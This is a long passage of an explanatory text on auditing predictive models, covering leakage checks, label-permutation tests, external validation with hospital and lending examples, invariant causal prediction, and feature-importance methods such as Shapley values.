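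Roth tested how often such intervals are right by calculating one from half of each dataset and checking whether it contained the AUC measured on the held-out half. It did only about 55% of the time, in both small and large datasets.

Some of that shortfall arises because the AUC from the held-out half has sampling error too. If both halves are equally noisy, even a perfect 95% interval would contain that AUC only about 83% of the time, but 55% is still well below that. Roth recommends leaving out the division by √k, which raised the figure from 55% to about 87%. In the example, the interval would then run from 0.57 to 0.65.

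Performance estimates are much more uncertain when the outcome is rare. One civil-war paper reported an AUC of 0.85 from test data containing only 11 outbreaks of war. Kapoor and Narayanan calculated a 95% interval from 0.66 to 0.95, and found no significant difference between that model and the models it was compared with.

### Searching for duplicates and giveaway features

To find duplicates, the auditor can list rows that match exactly, then rows that nearly match, and check which pairs are divided between the training and test sets. Putting both rows of each pair in the same set and scoring the model again shows how much the duplicates affected the score.

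Korkmaz's package compares rows by cosine similarity, x·y / (‖x‖ ‖y‖), which equals 1 when their values are in the same proportion. With a cut-off of 0.995, it found 21,435 near-identical pairs in the cancer data with one row in the training set and the other in the test set, even though each test fold was a whole study. Korkmaz suspects repeat measurements, or patients who appear in several studies, but warns that the count depends heavily on the cut-off. In a lending table with only a few columns, matching rows may be different people with similar finances, so customer ID numbers are a better way to find duplicates.

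To find features that give away the outcome, the auditor should check when each value is recorded. The number of calls from a lender's collections department would predict default very well, but it is always zero when someone applies. Kapoor and Narayanan mention a study that predicted high blood pressure partly from whether patients took drugs for it.

Automatic scans can miss all but the most blatant leaks. Korkmaz added a noisy copy of the outcome to the features in the cancer data. A scan that checked each feature separately missed the copy, because it had an AUC of only about 0.77 on its own and the scan flagged only features above 0.95. A second scan, which checked the features together, detected the leak.

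### Shuffling the labels

A label-permutation test compares a model's score with the scores that the same procedure achieves when the features carry no information about the label. The auditor shuffles the labels among the cases, reruns the whole procedure and records the score, then repeats this several hundred times. The p-value is

p = (1 + shuffled runs that score at least as high as the real one) / (1 + all shuffled runs)

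With 500 shuffles, the lowest possible value is about 0.002.

A faster version keeps the original model and compares its existing predictions with the shuffled labels. In Korkmaz's simulations, this version raised a false alarm in 7.8% of clean datasets with no signal, instead of the intended 5%. It took about 75 minutes, while refitting every model would have taken more than 100 hours.

A low p-value means that the predictions are associated with the label, but leakage can produce that association too. In the cancer data, the p-value was 0.002 both for the careful analysis and for one with planted leaks. The average of the shuffled scores is more useful for finding leaks, provided the auditor reruns every step. This average should be an AUC of about 0.5. If the developers chose features using all the rows, rerunning that step will select features that happen to match the shuffled labels,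 including those in the test set, and the average will rise above 0.5. This check misses a giveaway feature such as collections calls, because shuffling the labels breaks the link between the feature and the label.

Shuffling labels row by row also fails to detect models that recognise individuals. For example, a dataset might contain 100 images from each of ten patients, five of them ill, with the images split at random into training and test sets. A model that can tell the patients apart will score close to 100% even if it has learned nothing about the illness. Shuffling the labels image by image lowers its accuracy to about 50%, so the model appears to have found a real signal.

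Wadduwage and colleagues use a test they call proof by contradiction. They shuffle the labels between whole patients, so all images from one patient still share a label, and then retrain and retest the model. If the model does as well with the shuffled labels as with the true ones, its accuracy is not evidence that it detects the illness. With ten patients, there are 252 ways to choose which five to label as ill, so the lowest possible p-value is about 0.004.

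The researchers first tried the test on images of handwritten digits, treating each digit from 0 to 9 as a patient. A model separated 0–4 from 5–9 with 98.5% accuracy, but it did just as well with most other ways of dividing the digits into two groups of five, and the p-value was above 0.9. When the researchers rotated the images of 0–4 by about 45 degrees, giving that group a shared feature, accuracy rose to 99.9% and the p-value fell to 0.008. A different kind of model gave erratic results and had a p-value of 0.34 at the same rotation, so the test can miss a real signal.

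The researchers then turned to published biomedical data. Three models distinguished MRSA, a drug-resistant bacterium, from its treatable form with 70% to 80% accuracy, but their p-values were between 0.8 and 1. Such datasets can contain thousands of measurements from very few sources, and this one covered only five bacterial strains, two of them resistant. There are only ten ways to label two of five strains as resistant, so the p-value could not fall below 0.1 and no model could have passed. The sensible response is to collect more strains.

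Wadduwage and colleagues overstate what a low p-value shows when they describe it as causal evidence. In their demonstration, they created the signal by rotating one group of images. A hospital scanner that tilted every image of an ill patient would produce the same low p-value, even though the tilt does not cause the illness.

### Running the whole workflow on noise

Selection is a particular problem in finance, where researchers can try thousands of trading rules on one price history. *Spurious Predictability in Financial Machine Learning* (Nikolopoulos, 2026) proposes a falsification audit, which runs a team's entire workflow on artificial markets that offer no genuine profit.

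There are five such markets. One is pure noise, two have calm and turbulent periods, and one has returns driven by a single market-wide factor. In the fifth, prices bounce between buying and selling quotes, which creates a pattern that investors could not exploit. At each stage, the workflow picks its best rule on earlier data and tests it on later data. A workflow that repeatedly finds profits in these markets has a fault, such as using tomorrow's prices.

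If a workflow passes, the auditor runs it on real prices and measures the gap between the winning rule's test statistic in the period used to choose it and its statistic in the later period. In simulations with no signal, the best of ten rules looked statistically significant in the first period 40% of the time, and the best of 100 looked significant 99.9% of the time. In the later period, the winner's average statistic stayed at the level expected from chance, however many rules the workflow had tried.

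The pass mark needs changing before an auditor adopts this method. Nikolopoulos sets it from the workflow's own results on the artificial markets, so a leaky workflow that always does well there would get a higher pass mark. Basing the pass mark on a simple workflow known to be free of leaks would avoid this.

The audit can also reject real signals. It detected strong, frequent ones in every simulation but weak, rare ones in only 4.8% of simulations, no better than the 5% expected by chance. Nikolopoulos calls it "a stress test, not a certification" and recommends keeping some of the artificial markets secret so that teams cannot tune their workflows to pass.

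Lenders can apply the idea by randomly labeling 11% of past applicants as defaults and the rest as non-defaults, then running their full model-building process on the relabeled data. An AUC consistently above 0.5 on the test cases would point to a leak.

The invented lender's hour-only model should pass all of these checks. The hour is known as soon as someone applies, and no search over models inflated the score. On 1,000 new applicants, 95% of shuffled runs would have an AUC between roughly 0.45 and 0.55, well below the model's 0.61. The auditor could then report with confidence that night applicants in this population default more often than day applicants, whatever the cause.

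## Testing on other places and times, and what stability says about causes

The hour-only model has passed every check so far, but all the applicants came from the lender's home town. External validation tests a finished model on cases from a source not used to build it, such as another town, another hospital or a later year. (Splitting one dataset by site or date is an easier approximation.) External validation measures how well the model works under distribution shift, which is a difference between the data it was trained on and the data it is used on.

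### Choosing where to test

A new site is most informative when a suspected shortcut would fail there. For the hour-only model, that means a town with many well-paid night workers, such as one whose main employer is a hospital. Testing in a town with the same mix of employers as the original would add little.

Public benchmarks often lack such sites. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) work out which shifts would expose a model's reliance on an unstable feature, and conclude that most leading benchmarks do not contain them. On many benchmarks, the models that are most accurate on familiar data are also the most accurate on new data, but this does not show that shortcuts rarely do harm. Salaudeen and colleagues recommend looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic. A lender might use the months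 after a large employer closed, or after a redesign of the application form.

The number of sites matters as well as the number of cases. Ten thousand applicants from one new town give a precise result for that town, but they are only one observation of how the model performs in new towns. Suppose five towns gave AUCs of 0.50, 0.55, 0.58, 0.60 and 0.61. The average is 0.57, but a 95% range for a sixth, similar town is about 0.43 to 0.70.

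### Telling a changed case mix from a changed relation

AUC can fall at a new site even if the model is just as accurate for each kind of person. Suppose the lender expands into two towns. In the first, late-night adverts bring in extra night applicants who are like those at home. The second is a hospital town, where night applicants are no more likely than day applicants to have unstable income.

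| | Home town | Advertising town | Hospital town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share applying at night | 40% | 70% | 70% |
| Night applicants who default (model predicts 16.25%) | 16.25% | 16.25% | 7.5% |
| Day applicants who default (model predicts 7.5%) | 7.5% | 7.5% | 7.5% |
| Average prediction | 11% | 13.6% | 13.6% |
| Actual default rate | 11% | 13.6% | 7.5% |
| AUC | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.50 |

The advertising town has a different case mix but the same relation between hour and default. The model's AUC drops slightly because more of the applicants have similar predicted risks, but its calibration is perfect. In the hospital town, the relation has changed. The model predicts more than twice as many defaults among night applicants as actually occur, and it ranks people no better than chance.

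To separate the two effects, the auditor can reweight the home data to match the new town's mix. Night applicants get a weight of 70/40, or 1.75, and day applicants get 30/60, or 0.5. The model's AUC on the reweighted data is 0.58. That accounts for the whole drop in the advertising town, but in the hospital town a further 0.08 remains, and this part reflects the changed relation. Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization*, give the general formula for a model h whose loss on a case is ℓ:

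Expected loss at the new site = Σ ℓ(y, h(x)) × P_old(y | x) × P_new(x)

The sum runs over all values of x and y, and it is correct only if P(y | x) is the same at both sites. If there are many features, the auditor can estimate the weights by fitting a second model that distinguishes old cases from new ones. Weighting cannot correct for kinds of people at the new site who never appear in the old data.

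The auditor should also measure accuracy in the group where the model does worst, since an average can hide a failure. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched standard benchmarks and found subsets in which models that did better on familiar data did worse on new data. Some of these subsets contained over half of the test cases. But the group with the lowest score tends to look worse than it is. If a model is 90% accurate in each of ten groups, and the auditor tests 200 people per group, the lowest of the ten scores will average about 87%. The auditor should therefore name the groups in advance or check the worst one again on fresh cases.

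### Two failures in hospitals

The pneumonia model that learned to recognise hospitals comes from a 2018 study by Zech and colleagues, *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*. They trained a network on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where about 34% of the images showed pneumonia, and from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where about 1% did. The network had an AUC of 0.931 on held-out images from those two sources but only 0.815 on images from Indiana University.

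A rule that ranked every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient had an AUC of 0.861 on the pooled images. That shortcut cannot rank patients within a single hospital, so an auditor could have found the weakness without outside data by calculating the AUC separately for each hospital.

The second case is a warning score for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Epic, a large US supplier of electronic health records, had reported AUCs between 0.76 and 0.83 for it. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Wong and colleagues tested the score on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63. At the threshold they studied, it raised alerts in 18% of stays but missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis. Epic and the Michigan researchers defined sepsis differently, so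 the gap between their AUCs cannot be attributed to the change of hospital alone.

A later study at Michigan, Kamran and colleagues' *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), points to another cause. It found an AUC of 0.62 for predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis. When the researchers also excluded predictions made after doctors had recognised the illness, the AUC fell to about chance. The score had probably picked up signs of the doctors' own suspicions, such as orders for tests. Epic released a revised version of the model in 2022 and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data.

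### Using differences between settings to find causes

Data from several sites can also help to identify causes. The relation between an outcome and the full set of its direct causes should stay the same when other parts of the system change, provided that nothing changes the way the outcome responds to those causes. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turn this idea into an algorithm called invariant causal prediction:

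1. List every possible set of features, including the empty set.
2. For each set, fit one regression to the data from all settings. Test whether its errors have the same mean and the same variance in every setting, and reject the set if they differ significantly.
3. Keep only the features that appear in every set that passed.

A slower version fits the regression separately in each setting and tests whether the coefficients and the size of the errors agree.

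Suppose that Y is the severity of a disease, X1 is exposure to something that causes it, and X2 is a laboratory measurement of severity. All variables have a mean of zero, and e and u are independent, normally distributed errors:

Y = X1 + e, with var(e) = 1

X2 = Y + u

In setting A, var(X1) = 1 and var(u) = 1. In setting B, exposure varies more and the laboratory is less precise, so var(X1) = 3 and var(u) = 4. With unlimited data, separate regressions in the two settings would give these results:

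| Features used | Best prediction in A | Error variance in A | Best prediction in B | Error variance in B | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 | No |
| X1 | X1 | 1 | X1 | 1 | Yes |
| X2 | 0.67 X2 | 0.67 | 0.5 X2 | 2 | No |
| X1 and X2 | 0.5 X1 + 0.5 X2 | 0.5 | 0.8 X1 + 0.2 X2 | 0.8 | No |

Only the set containing X1 passes, so the algorithm correctly returns X1. The last row fails because X2 predicts severity less accurately when the laboratory is less precise, so the best weight on X2 falls from 0.5 to 0.2.

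The final step matters when several sets pass. If the laboratories were equally precise, with var(u) = 1 in both settings, the best prediction from both features would be 0.5 X1 + 0.5 X2 in each setting. The set containing both features would then pass, even though X2 is a consequence of the disease. The set with X1 alone would also pass, so the final step would keep only X1, the one feature in both sets.

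Suppose instead that var(X1) is 1 in both settings, while the laboratories still differ. The variance of Y is then 2 in both, so the empty set passes along with the set containing X1. These sets share no features, so the algorithm returns nothing. An empty result therefore does not mean that X1 has no effect. The algorithm also usually returns nothing when the settings differ only slightly. If var(X1) were 1 in A and 1.2 in B, a 5% test of equal variance with 100 patients in each setting would reject the empty set only about 8% of the time. Rejecting it 80% of the time would take about 3,500 patients in each setting.

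This caution lets the method limit false discoveries. If each test wrongly rejects a stable set at most 5% of the time, the chance that the answer includes any feature outside the true set of causes is also at most 5%. This holds without correcting for the number of sets tested, because if the true set passes its own test, the final step removes every feature outside it, regardless of the other results.

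The settings can be experiments, hospitals or years, and the auditor does not need to know what changed between them. An auditor can also divide a single dataset by a variable that the outcome cannot affect, such as the year of application. It would not be valid to divide loans by whether a debt collector later called, because default leads to those calls. Testing every set of features takes a lot of computation, since 20 features form more than a million sets.

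The guarantee requires that no setting changes how the outcome is produced, as a new definition of default would. It also requires a stable set among the recorded features, and hidden confounders must generally be absent for that set to consist of causes. *Package {InvariantCausalPrediction}*, Meinshausen's manual for the method's software, lists a variant that allows hidden variables but assumes that the settings differ only by shifts added to the variables.

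### Why a model with every feature may still transfer better

A stable model is not necessarily the more accurate one. Suppose that a hospital in setting A fits a model to both features, giving 0.5 X1 + 0.5 X2, and then uses it elsewhere without refitting. The prediction error is 0.5e − 0.5u, so its variance, which is also the average squared error, is

0.25 × (1 + var(u))

This is 0.5 in setting A and 1.25 in setting B. A model that uses only X1 has an error of 1 in both. The model with both features is better in A and worse in B, and the two models have equal error when var(u) = 3. Dropping the measurement would reduce the error only if the laboratory's error variance more than tripled from its value in A. If the hospital in B refitted the model to its own patients, using both features would again be better, with an error of 0.8.

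This trade-off helps to explain a striking result. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, compared models on 16 prediction tasks in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Each dataset was divided into domains, such as states or groups of people, so that they could train on some and test on another. They consulted published research and a medical practitioner to sort the features, as in this example for diabetes:

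| Class | Rule | Examples for diabetes |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | The feature almost certainly affects the outcome, and the reverse is hard to argue | Sex, education, former smoking, marital status |
| Arguably causal | All causal features, plus those that may both affect the outcome and respond to it, and those that plausibly affect it | Obesity, diet, physical activity |
| Anti-causal | The outcome almost certainly affects the feature, and the reverse is hard to argue | High blood pressure, heart disease, stroke |

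In all 16 tasks, models that used every available feature had the best accuracy, within the margin of error, in both familiar and new domains. In seven tasks, they also lost significantly less accuracy than the causal models when moved to a new domain. The causal models lost less accuracy in only one task, predicting hospital deaths, where they predicted the more common outcome for everyone.

The most surprising result was that adding anti-causal features to the causal ones improved accuracy in new domains in all five tasks that had them. Models trained on anti-causal features alone did no better than a constant guess in familiar domains, and in two tasks they did extremely badly in new ones.

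The comparison puts the causal models at a disadvantage because the strict class is so small. For predicting hospital deaths, it contained five of 7,491 features, and in seven of the 16 tasks, models limited to causal features did little more than predict the majority outcome. Models using the broader class of arguably causal features did much better, and in 15 tasks their loss of accuracy in new domains was indistinguishable from that of models using all features.

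Nastl and Hardt say that their results do not contradict the theory behind causal prediction, which guarantees the lowest worst-case error when the model has all the direct causes and the other features may shift by any amount. Ordinary shifts between states or hospitals may be much milder, and datasets often lack important causes. Nastl and Hardt also acknowledge that they probably misclassified some features, although changing one feature at a time almost never altered the result. The exception was a task of predicting whether pupils answer questions correctly, where removing the skill being tested improved accuracy in new domains, even though that skill is clearly a cause.

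They tested only tabular data. They suggest that causal methods might help in predicting deaths from pneumonia outside hospital, where the asthma pattern would be dangerous, and in predicting hospital deaths after a change of computer system.

### Hidden confounders and small samples

A later paper, *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025), attributes these results to hidden confounders whose distribution differs between places. In the hospital town, for example, default still depends on income in the same way, but the hour carries different information about income, so the relation between hour and default changes. Another feature that reflects income, such as a savings balance, could make the predictions more reliable without itself causing default.

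Their experiments also show where most of the improvement comes from. These are average accuracies for XGBoost, a widely used method that combines many decision trees:

| Features used | Familiar domains | New domains |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | 81.2% | 69.9% |
| Arguably causal | 84.8% | 76.7% |
| All | 85.2% | 77.0% |

Going from the causal to the arguably causal features added almost seven points in new domains, while including the rest added only 0.3 more. A simple neural network did slightly worse with all the features (73.3%) than with the arguably causal ones (73.8%). Much of the apparent advantage of ignoring causation may therefore come from adding back likely causes that the strictly causal set left out.

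The evidence for hidden confounding in the real datasets is indirect. Reddy and colleagues found that the features, the outcomes and the relations between them all differed across domains, which a shifting confounder would produce. But a cause can also have different effects in different places. Nastl and Hardt mention research in which smaller classes improved teaching outcomes much more in Tennessee than in California.

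*How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) examines how many cases it takes to benefit from causal knowledge. Its example has two causes and two symptoms, and a new site where both causes and one symptom shift by t standard deviations of the noise. A model with all four features has an error of 1/3 + t²/9. A model with only the two causes has an error of 1 however large the shift, and adding the unshifted symptom, which gives the best stable set, lowers the error to 1/2. The full model is therefore better than the causes alone until t reaches about 2.4, and better than the best stable set until t reaches about 1.2.

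An auditor cannot work out from the original sites' data which symptom will shift at the next site, but can find out from a few labelled cases collected there. Kostin and colleagues prove that the number of cases needed is roughly inversely proportional to the difference in error between the candidate models. In their simulations, eight labelled cases were much better than four at moderate shifts. Large shifts are easier to handle because the bad models are soon easy to identify.

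In setting B of the disease example, the models' errors are 1.25 and 1, and an auditor would need about 500 patients with known outcomes to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. If the laboratory were so poor that var(u) = 9, the errors would be 2.5 and 1, and about 50 patients would be enough.

### Learning stable features automatically

Invariant causal prediction needs a list of meaningful features, which an image does not have. Invariant risk minimization, which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, instead trains a network to build its own features. The training aims for features for which the same final prediction rule is best in every training setting, in the hope that these features reflect causes.

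Invariant risk minimization can fail when the shortcut's relationship to the outcome does not change across the training settings. In the disease example with equally precise laboratories, 0.5 X1 + 0.5 X2 is the best rule in both settings and has a lower error than X1 alone, so nothing in the training data would lead the method to drop the laboratory measurement. At a third hospital with var(u) = 9, the model's error would rise from 0.5 to 2.5. Kostin and colleagues describe the same failure in their four-feature example, where the method produces the ordinary full model.

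Vuong, Vo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Domain Generalization Fail?* that such methods rely on having enough varied settings, a condition nobody can verify from only a few settings. They add that training a network to ignore differences between settings may also remove information it needs.

Results on real data have been poor. Nastl and Hardt tried invariant risk minimization and four related methods on eight tasks, and none improved on a standard model with the arguably causal features. Reddy and colleagues report an average accuracy in new domains of 64.9% for invariant risk minimization and 77.0% for XGBoost, though they chose the settings randomly rather than tuning them. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) reports that, in medical data with artificial shortcuts, methods designed for new domains beat ordinary training significantly only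 when the shortcut was extremely strong, and even then did much worse than an ordinary model trained without the shortcut.

### What stability and good transfer can show

The lender's two new towns show how much a causal conclusion depends on the recorded features. Suppose the auditor applies invariant causal prediction to the home town and the hospital town, with application hour and income stability recorded. The overall default rate differs between the towns, and so does the rate among night applicants, so the empty set and the hour alone fail the invariance test. Income passes with or without the hour, because 20% of people with unstable income and 5% of the rest default in both towns. Income is the only feature in both passing sets, so the algorithm correctly returns it.

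If nobody had recorded income, no set would pass. When no set passes, a cause may be missing or the outcome's mechanism may have changed. Kostin and colleagues found that the method accepted no set in real gene-expression data.

The test is more misleading in the advertising town. Without income on file, the empty set fails because the overall default rate rises from 11% to 13.6%, but the hour passes because night and day applicants each default at the same rate as at home. The algorithm would wrongly return the hour of application as a cause of default, and more applicants would only make the auditor more confident in that answer. If the lender had recorded income, income alone would also pass. The two sets would have nothing in common, so the algorithm would return nothing.

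An auditor who presents stability as evidence of causation therefore has to defend the assumption that no important common cause is missing. The evidence is stronger if the settings differ in many ways, because a relation affected by a hidden confounder is then less likely to stay the same in all of them.

Good transfer also does not show that a model relies on causes. Jalaldoust and colleagues construct an example with ten causes of an outcome and two other features, one of them a consequence of the outcome. A model that uses only the ten causes is wrong 20% of the time in both training settings and in a new one. A model that adds an unstable feature is wrong at most 4% of the time in training but 49% of the time in the new setting. A model that uses only the consequence, and none of the causes, is wrong between 3% and 5% of the time in all three settings, because the process that produces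 this feature does not change.

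## Finding out which inputs the model uses

A model can work well in a new town without relying on causes, so the auditor also needs to know which inputs its predictions depend on. The hour-only model has one input, but most models have dozens or thousands. Auditors use importance scores to find the ones that matter. The common scores measure different things, and one can rate a feature as important while another rates the same feature as irrelevant.

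### Scrambling a feature or refitting without it

Permutation importance measures how much worse a finished model predicts when an auditor scrambles one feature:

1. Calculate the model's average loss on held-out cases.
2. Shuffle the feature's values among those cases, leaving the other features and the labels in place.
3. Calculate the average loss again without retraining the model.
4. Repeat with other shuffles and average the increase.

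For a model f, a loss function L and a feature j, this is

Importance of j = average L(y, f(x with feature j shuffled)) − average L(y, f(x))

Fisher and colleagues' reliance ratio divides the same two losses instead of subtracting them.

Refitting tests whether the developers could do without feature j. The auditor trains a new model without it and calculates R₋ⱼ − R, where R is the lowest expected loss this type of model can reach with all the features and R₋ⱼ is the lowest it can reach without j.

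Suppose the lender stores the hour twice, once from the application form and once from the server's log, and the model averages the two. Shuffling the form's hour raises the loss from 0.0961 to 0.0970, which shows that the model uses it. Refitting without one of the two hours leaves the loss at 0.0961, because the other carries the same information. An auditor who only refitted the model would conclude that neither feature matters, although they are the only features the model uses. Raskutti and colleagues found this problem in simulations with near-duplicate features, where the features that determined the outcome scored no higher than noise under refitting.

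Shuffling an input can create unrealistic combinations. If a model uses age and years in work, shuffling age may produce a 20-year-old with 30 years of employment. The training data contains no such person, so the model's prediction may be erratic, and this may affect the importance score. Editing inputs in matched pairs gives the auditor more control over which combinations to test.

### Partial dependence

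Partial dependence shows how the model's average prediction changes as the auditor changes one feature. The auditor sets the feature to the same value v in every case, averages the predictions, and repeats this for other values to draw a curve:

PDⱼ(v) = E[f(v, X₋ⱼ)]

Here X₋ⱼ stands for all the other features, which keep their recorded values.

A model can use a feature even if the feature's curve is flat. Suppose applying at night raises the predicted risk by four percentage points for employees and lowers it by four for self-employed people, and the two groups are the same size. The effects would cancel out, so the curve for the hour would be flat. Separate curves for the two groups would show the effect, but only if the auditor thought to divide people by type of work.

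Partial dependence can also create implausible cases. Accumulated local effects, a related method, avoids most of them by making only small changes to an input and averaging the effects among cases whose values are already close to the one being examined. Opposite effects in different cases can still cancel out in the average.

### Shapley values

Shapley values explain a single prediction by dividing its difference from the average prediction among the features. They come from game theory, where they share out a payoff among players. Jullum, Olsen and colleagues (2025), in *shapr*, give the formula for a model with M features:

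φⱼ = Σ [|S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] × [v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of features that excludes j, and v(S) is the prediction when only the features in S are known. Equivalently, feature j's score is the average change in the prediction when j is revealed, over all possible orders of revealing the features one at a time.

A model usually can't make a prediction with some of its inputs missing, so the auditor has to choose a definition of v(S). The marginal version fills in the unknown features with values from the whole population, while the conditional version uses values from people who share the known features.

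Take a model f = x1 that ignores its second input, and suppose that x2 always equals x1 in the data and both have a mean of 0. For the point (1, 1), the values are:

| Known features | Marginal v | Conditional v |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| x1 = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x2 = 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The versions differ only in the third row. Knowing that x2 is 1 reveals that x1 is 1 too, but the marginal version ignores this and fills in x1 with its population average of 0. With two features there are two equally likely orders, so the marginal scores are

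φ1 = ½(1 − 0) + ½(1 − 0) = 1

φ2 = ½(0 − 0) + ½(1 − 1) = 0

and the conditional scores are

φ1 = φ2 = ½(1 − 0) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.5

### The dispute over marginal and conditional values

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) use a similar example in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* to argue for the marginal version. They consider it wrong to give x2 any credit, because changing x2 never changes the model's output. Jullum and colleagues prefer the conditional version because the marginal one runs the model on implausible combinations, such as x1 = 0 and x2 = 1, where its output has little practical meaning.

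Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice between marginal and conditional values depends on the purpose. They first trained a model on loans from the lending site LendingClub. For each applicant, they replaced up to ten of the highest-scoring features with their average values. The predicted risk of default fell much further when they used marginal values to score the features. They then simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes and fitted a model that tends to select one gene from each correlated group. Conditional values recovered more of the 40 genes because they also gave credit to genes the model had left out. The simulation had no hidden confounders, so it does not show that conditional values find causes in ordinary data.

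Chen and colleagues explained a model that predicted five-year mortality without body mass index. Conditional values still gave body mass index some credit because it is correlated with features the model did use, such as waist circumference. That credit could help an auditor find stand-ins for an attribute the developers deliberately left out, but it is wrong if the auditor wants to know whether the model uses body mass index.

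The marginal version is therefore better for measuring model reliance, as long as the auditor checks for implausible combinations. Gnasso (2026), in *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*, considers the dispute unsettled and treats the versions as measures of different quantities. Most software packages calculate marginal values, while Jullum and colleagues' package focuses on conditional ones, so an audit report should name the version used. The choice of attribution method can also greatly change the explanation. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* cites a comparison of six methods in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

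Marginal values are also called "interventional", which can be misunderstood because the intervention changes the model's input, not the world. It is like typing "day" into the lender's software for someone who applied at night. Janzing and colleagues explicitly distinguish a person's true features from the numbers entered into the program.

Some versions of Shapley values use causal relations between the features. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) defines v(S) as the model's average output after an intervention sets the features in S and those changes affect the other features. In the example, if x2 causes x1, setting x2 to 1 also makes x1 equal 1, and each feature gets 0.5. If x1 causes x2, or a third factor causes both, setting x2 leaves x1 unchanged, and x1 gets all the credit. Asymmetric Shapley values average only over orders in which causes come before their effects. If x2 causes x1,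 their conditional form gives x2 all the credit. Both approaches require the auditor to supply the causal relations, and they still explain the model's output, not the outcome it predicts.

### Features that help without being informative alone

A feature can get a high score even if it is useless by itself. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, imagine a doctor testing for diabetes by measuring blood glucose in a patient who has ignored instructions to skip breakfast. Glucose (G) depends on the carbohydrates eaten (C), on whether the patient has diabetes (Y = 1) and on random variation (U):

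G = 85 + 0.4C + 40Y + U

In their example, 15% of patients have diabetes, carbohydrate intake (C) averages 60 and U has a standard deviation of 10. C is unrelated to diabetes, so a model given only C should predict 15% for everyone.

C becomes very useful once glucose is also an input. For a patient with a glucose reading of 140, the probability of diabetes is about 93.5% if C is 60 but only about 0.1% if C is 120, because the large breakfast explains the high reading. An accurate model must use C, so shuffling C would make its predictions much worse. Conditional Shapley values associate a high C with a lower risk of diabetes, and a careless reader might conclude that a big breakfast protects against it.

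Statisticians call a feature like C a suppressor because it removes irrelevant variation from another feature. Breakfast and diabetes both affect glucose, so they become correlated among patients with the same glucose reading, as in Berkson's paradox.

Martin and Haufe's remedy is to measure how much information a feature gives about the outcome when someone sets the other features instead of observing them. If someone fixed a patient's glucose artificially, breakfast would give no information about diabetes. C therefore gets a score of zero, and glucose gets the credit for the more accurate reading that C makes possible. The method needs a correct causal diagram and becomes slow with many features. Its scores also don't measure how much the model relies on each feature, which is what the auditor needs to know. C scores zero even though the model relies on it heavily, and the model's predictions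 would be less accurate at a clinic with unreliable carbohydrate records.

### What "no importance" can mean

Raskutti and colleagues sort these disagreements by asking what each method would count as no importance at all. They distinguish several null hypotheses, which give different answers for the hour of a loan application when the lender also has income on file:

| Null hypothesis | Statement | How to check it | Does the hour matter? |
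|---|---|---|---|
| Functional | Changing the input never changes the model's output | Run the model on altered inputs | Yes in the hour-only model, no in a model that uses only income |
| Marginal | The feature and the outcome are independent | Measure their association | Yes: 16.25% of night applicants default, against 7.5% of day applicants |
| Conditional | They are independent once the other features are known | Conditional independence test | No: default rates are the same within each income group |
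| Risk-based | The lowest achievable loss is the same without the feature | Refit the model | No: 0.0925 either way |
| Causal | Changing the feature in the world does not change the outcome | Randomised change to the feature | No: 11% either way |

These hypotheses are equivalent only in special cases. For example, the marginal and causal hypotheses are equivalent if an experimenter assigns the feature at random. The risk-based hypothesis depends on the type of model. Suppose the outcome is the square of x1, and x2 is a stored copy of that square. A linear model predicts less accurately without x2, even though x1 contains the same information.

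A feature can also be unimportant alone but essential in combination with another. Suppose a customer's card and device are each equally likely to be domestic or foreign, independently of each other, and a payment is fraudulent exactly when the two differ. Neither location predicts fraud by itself, but together they predict it perfectly. Screening out features that have no individual association with fraud would discard both.

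A score of zero can mislead too. Marginal Shapley values are always zero for an input the model ignores, but they can also be zero for one it uses, if its contributions cancel out across the different orders in which inputs are added.

### Testing for information beyond the other features

A conditional independence test checks whether a feature helps predict the outcome once the other features are known. If income were the only other feature and had two categories, the lender could compare night and day applicants within each category. But with dozens of features, hardly any two applicants match on all of them, so the auditor has to model part of the data.

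The conditional randomization test, which Candès and colleagues proposed in 2018, models the feature and leaves the outcome alone:

1. Choose a statistic that measures the link between the feature and the outcome, such as the gap in default rates.
2. Estimate how the feature depends on the other features, without using the outcome.
3. For each case, draw a new value of the feature from that estimated distribution. Keep the outcome and the other features as they are, and recalculate the statistic.
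4. Repeat this many times and calculate the p-value as in the label-permutation test.

In the lending data, three in four applicants with unstable income apply at night, compared with one in six of those with stable income. The auditor redraws each applicant's hour at random, using the probabilities for their income group. The real gap in default rates between night and day applicants is 8.75 percentage points, and the redrawn data have the same gap on average, so the test finds no evidence that the hour helps predict default once income is known. An ordinary shuffle of the hour among all 1,000 applicants tests the marginal hypothesis, which is that the hour and default are unrelated when income is ignored. It would give an average gap of zero, and the real gap would look highly significant.

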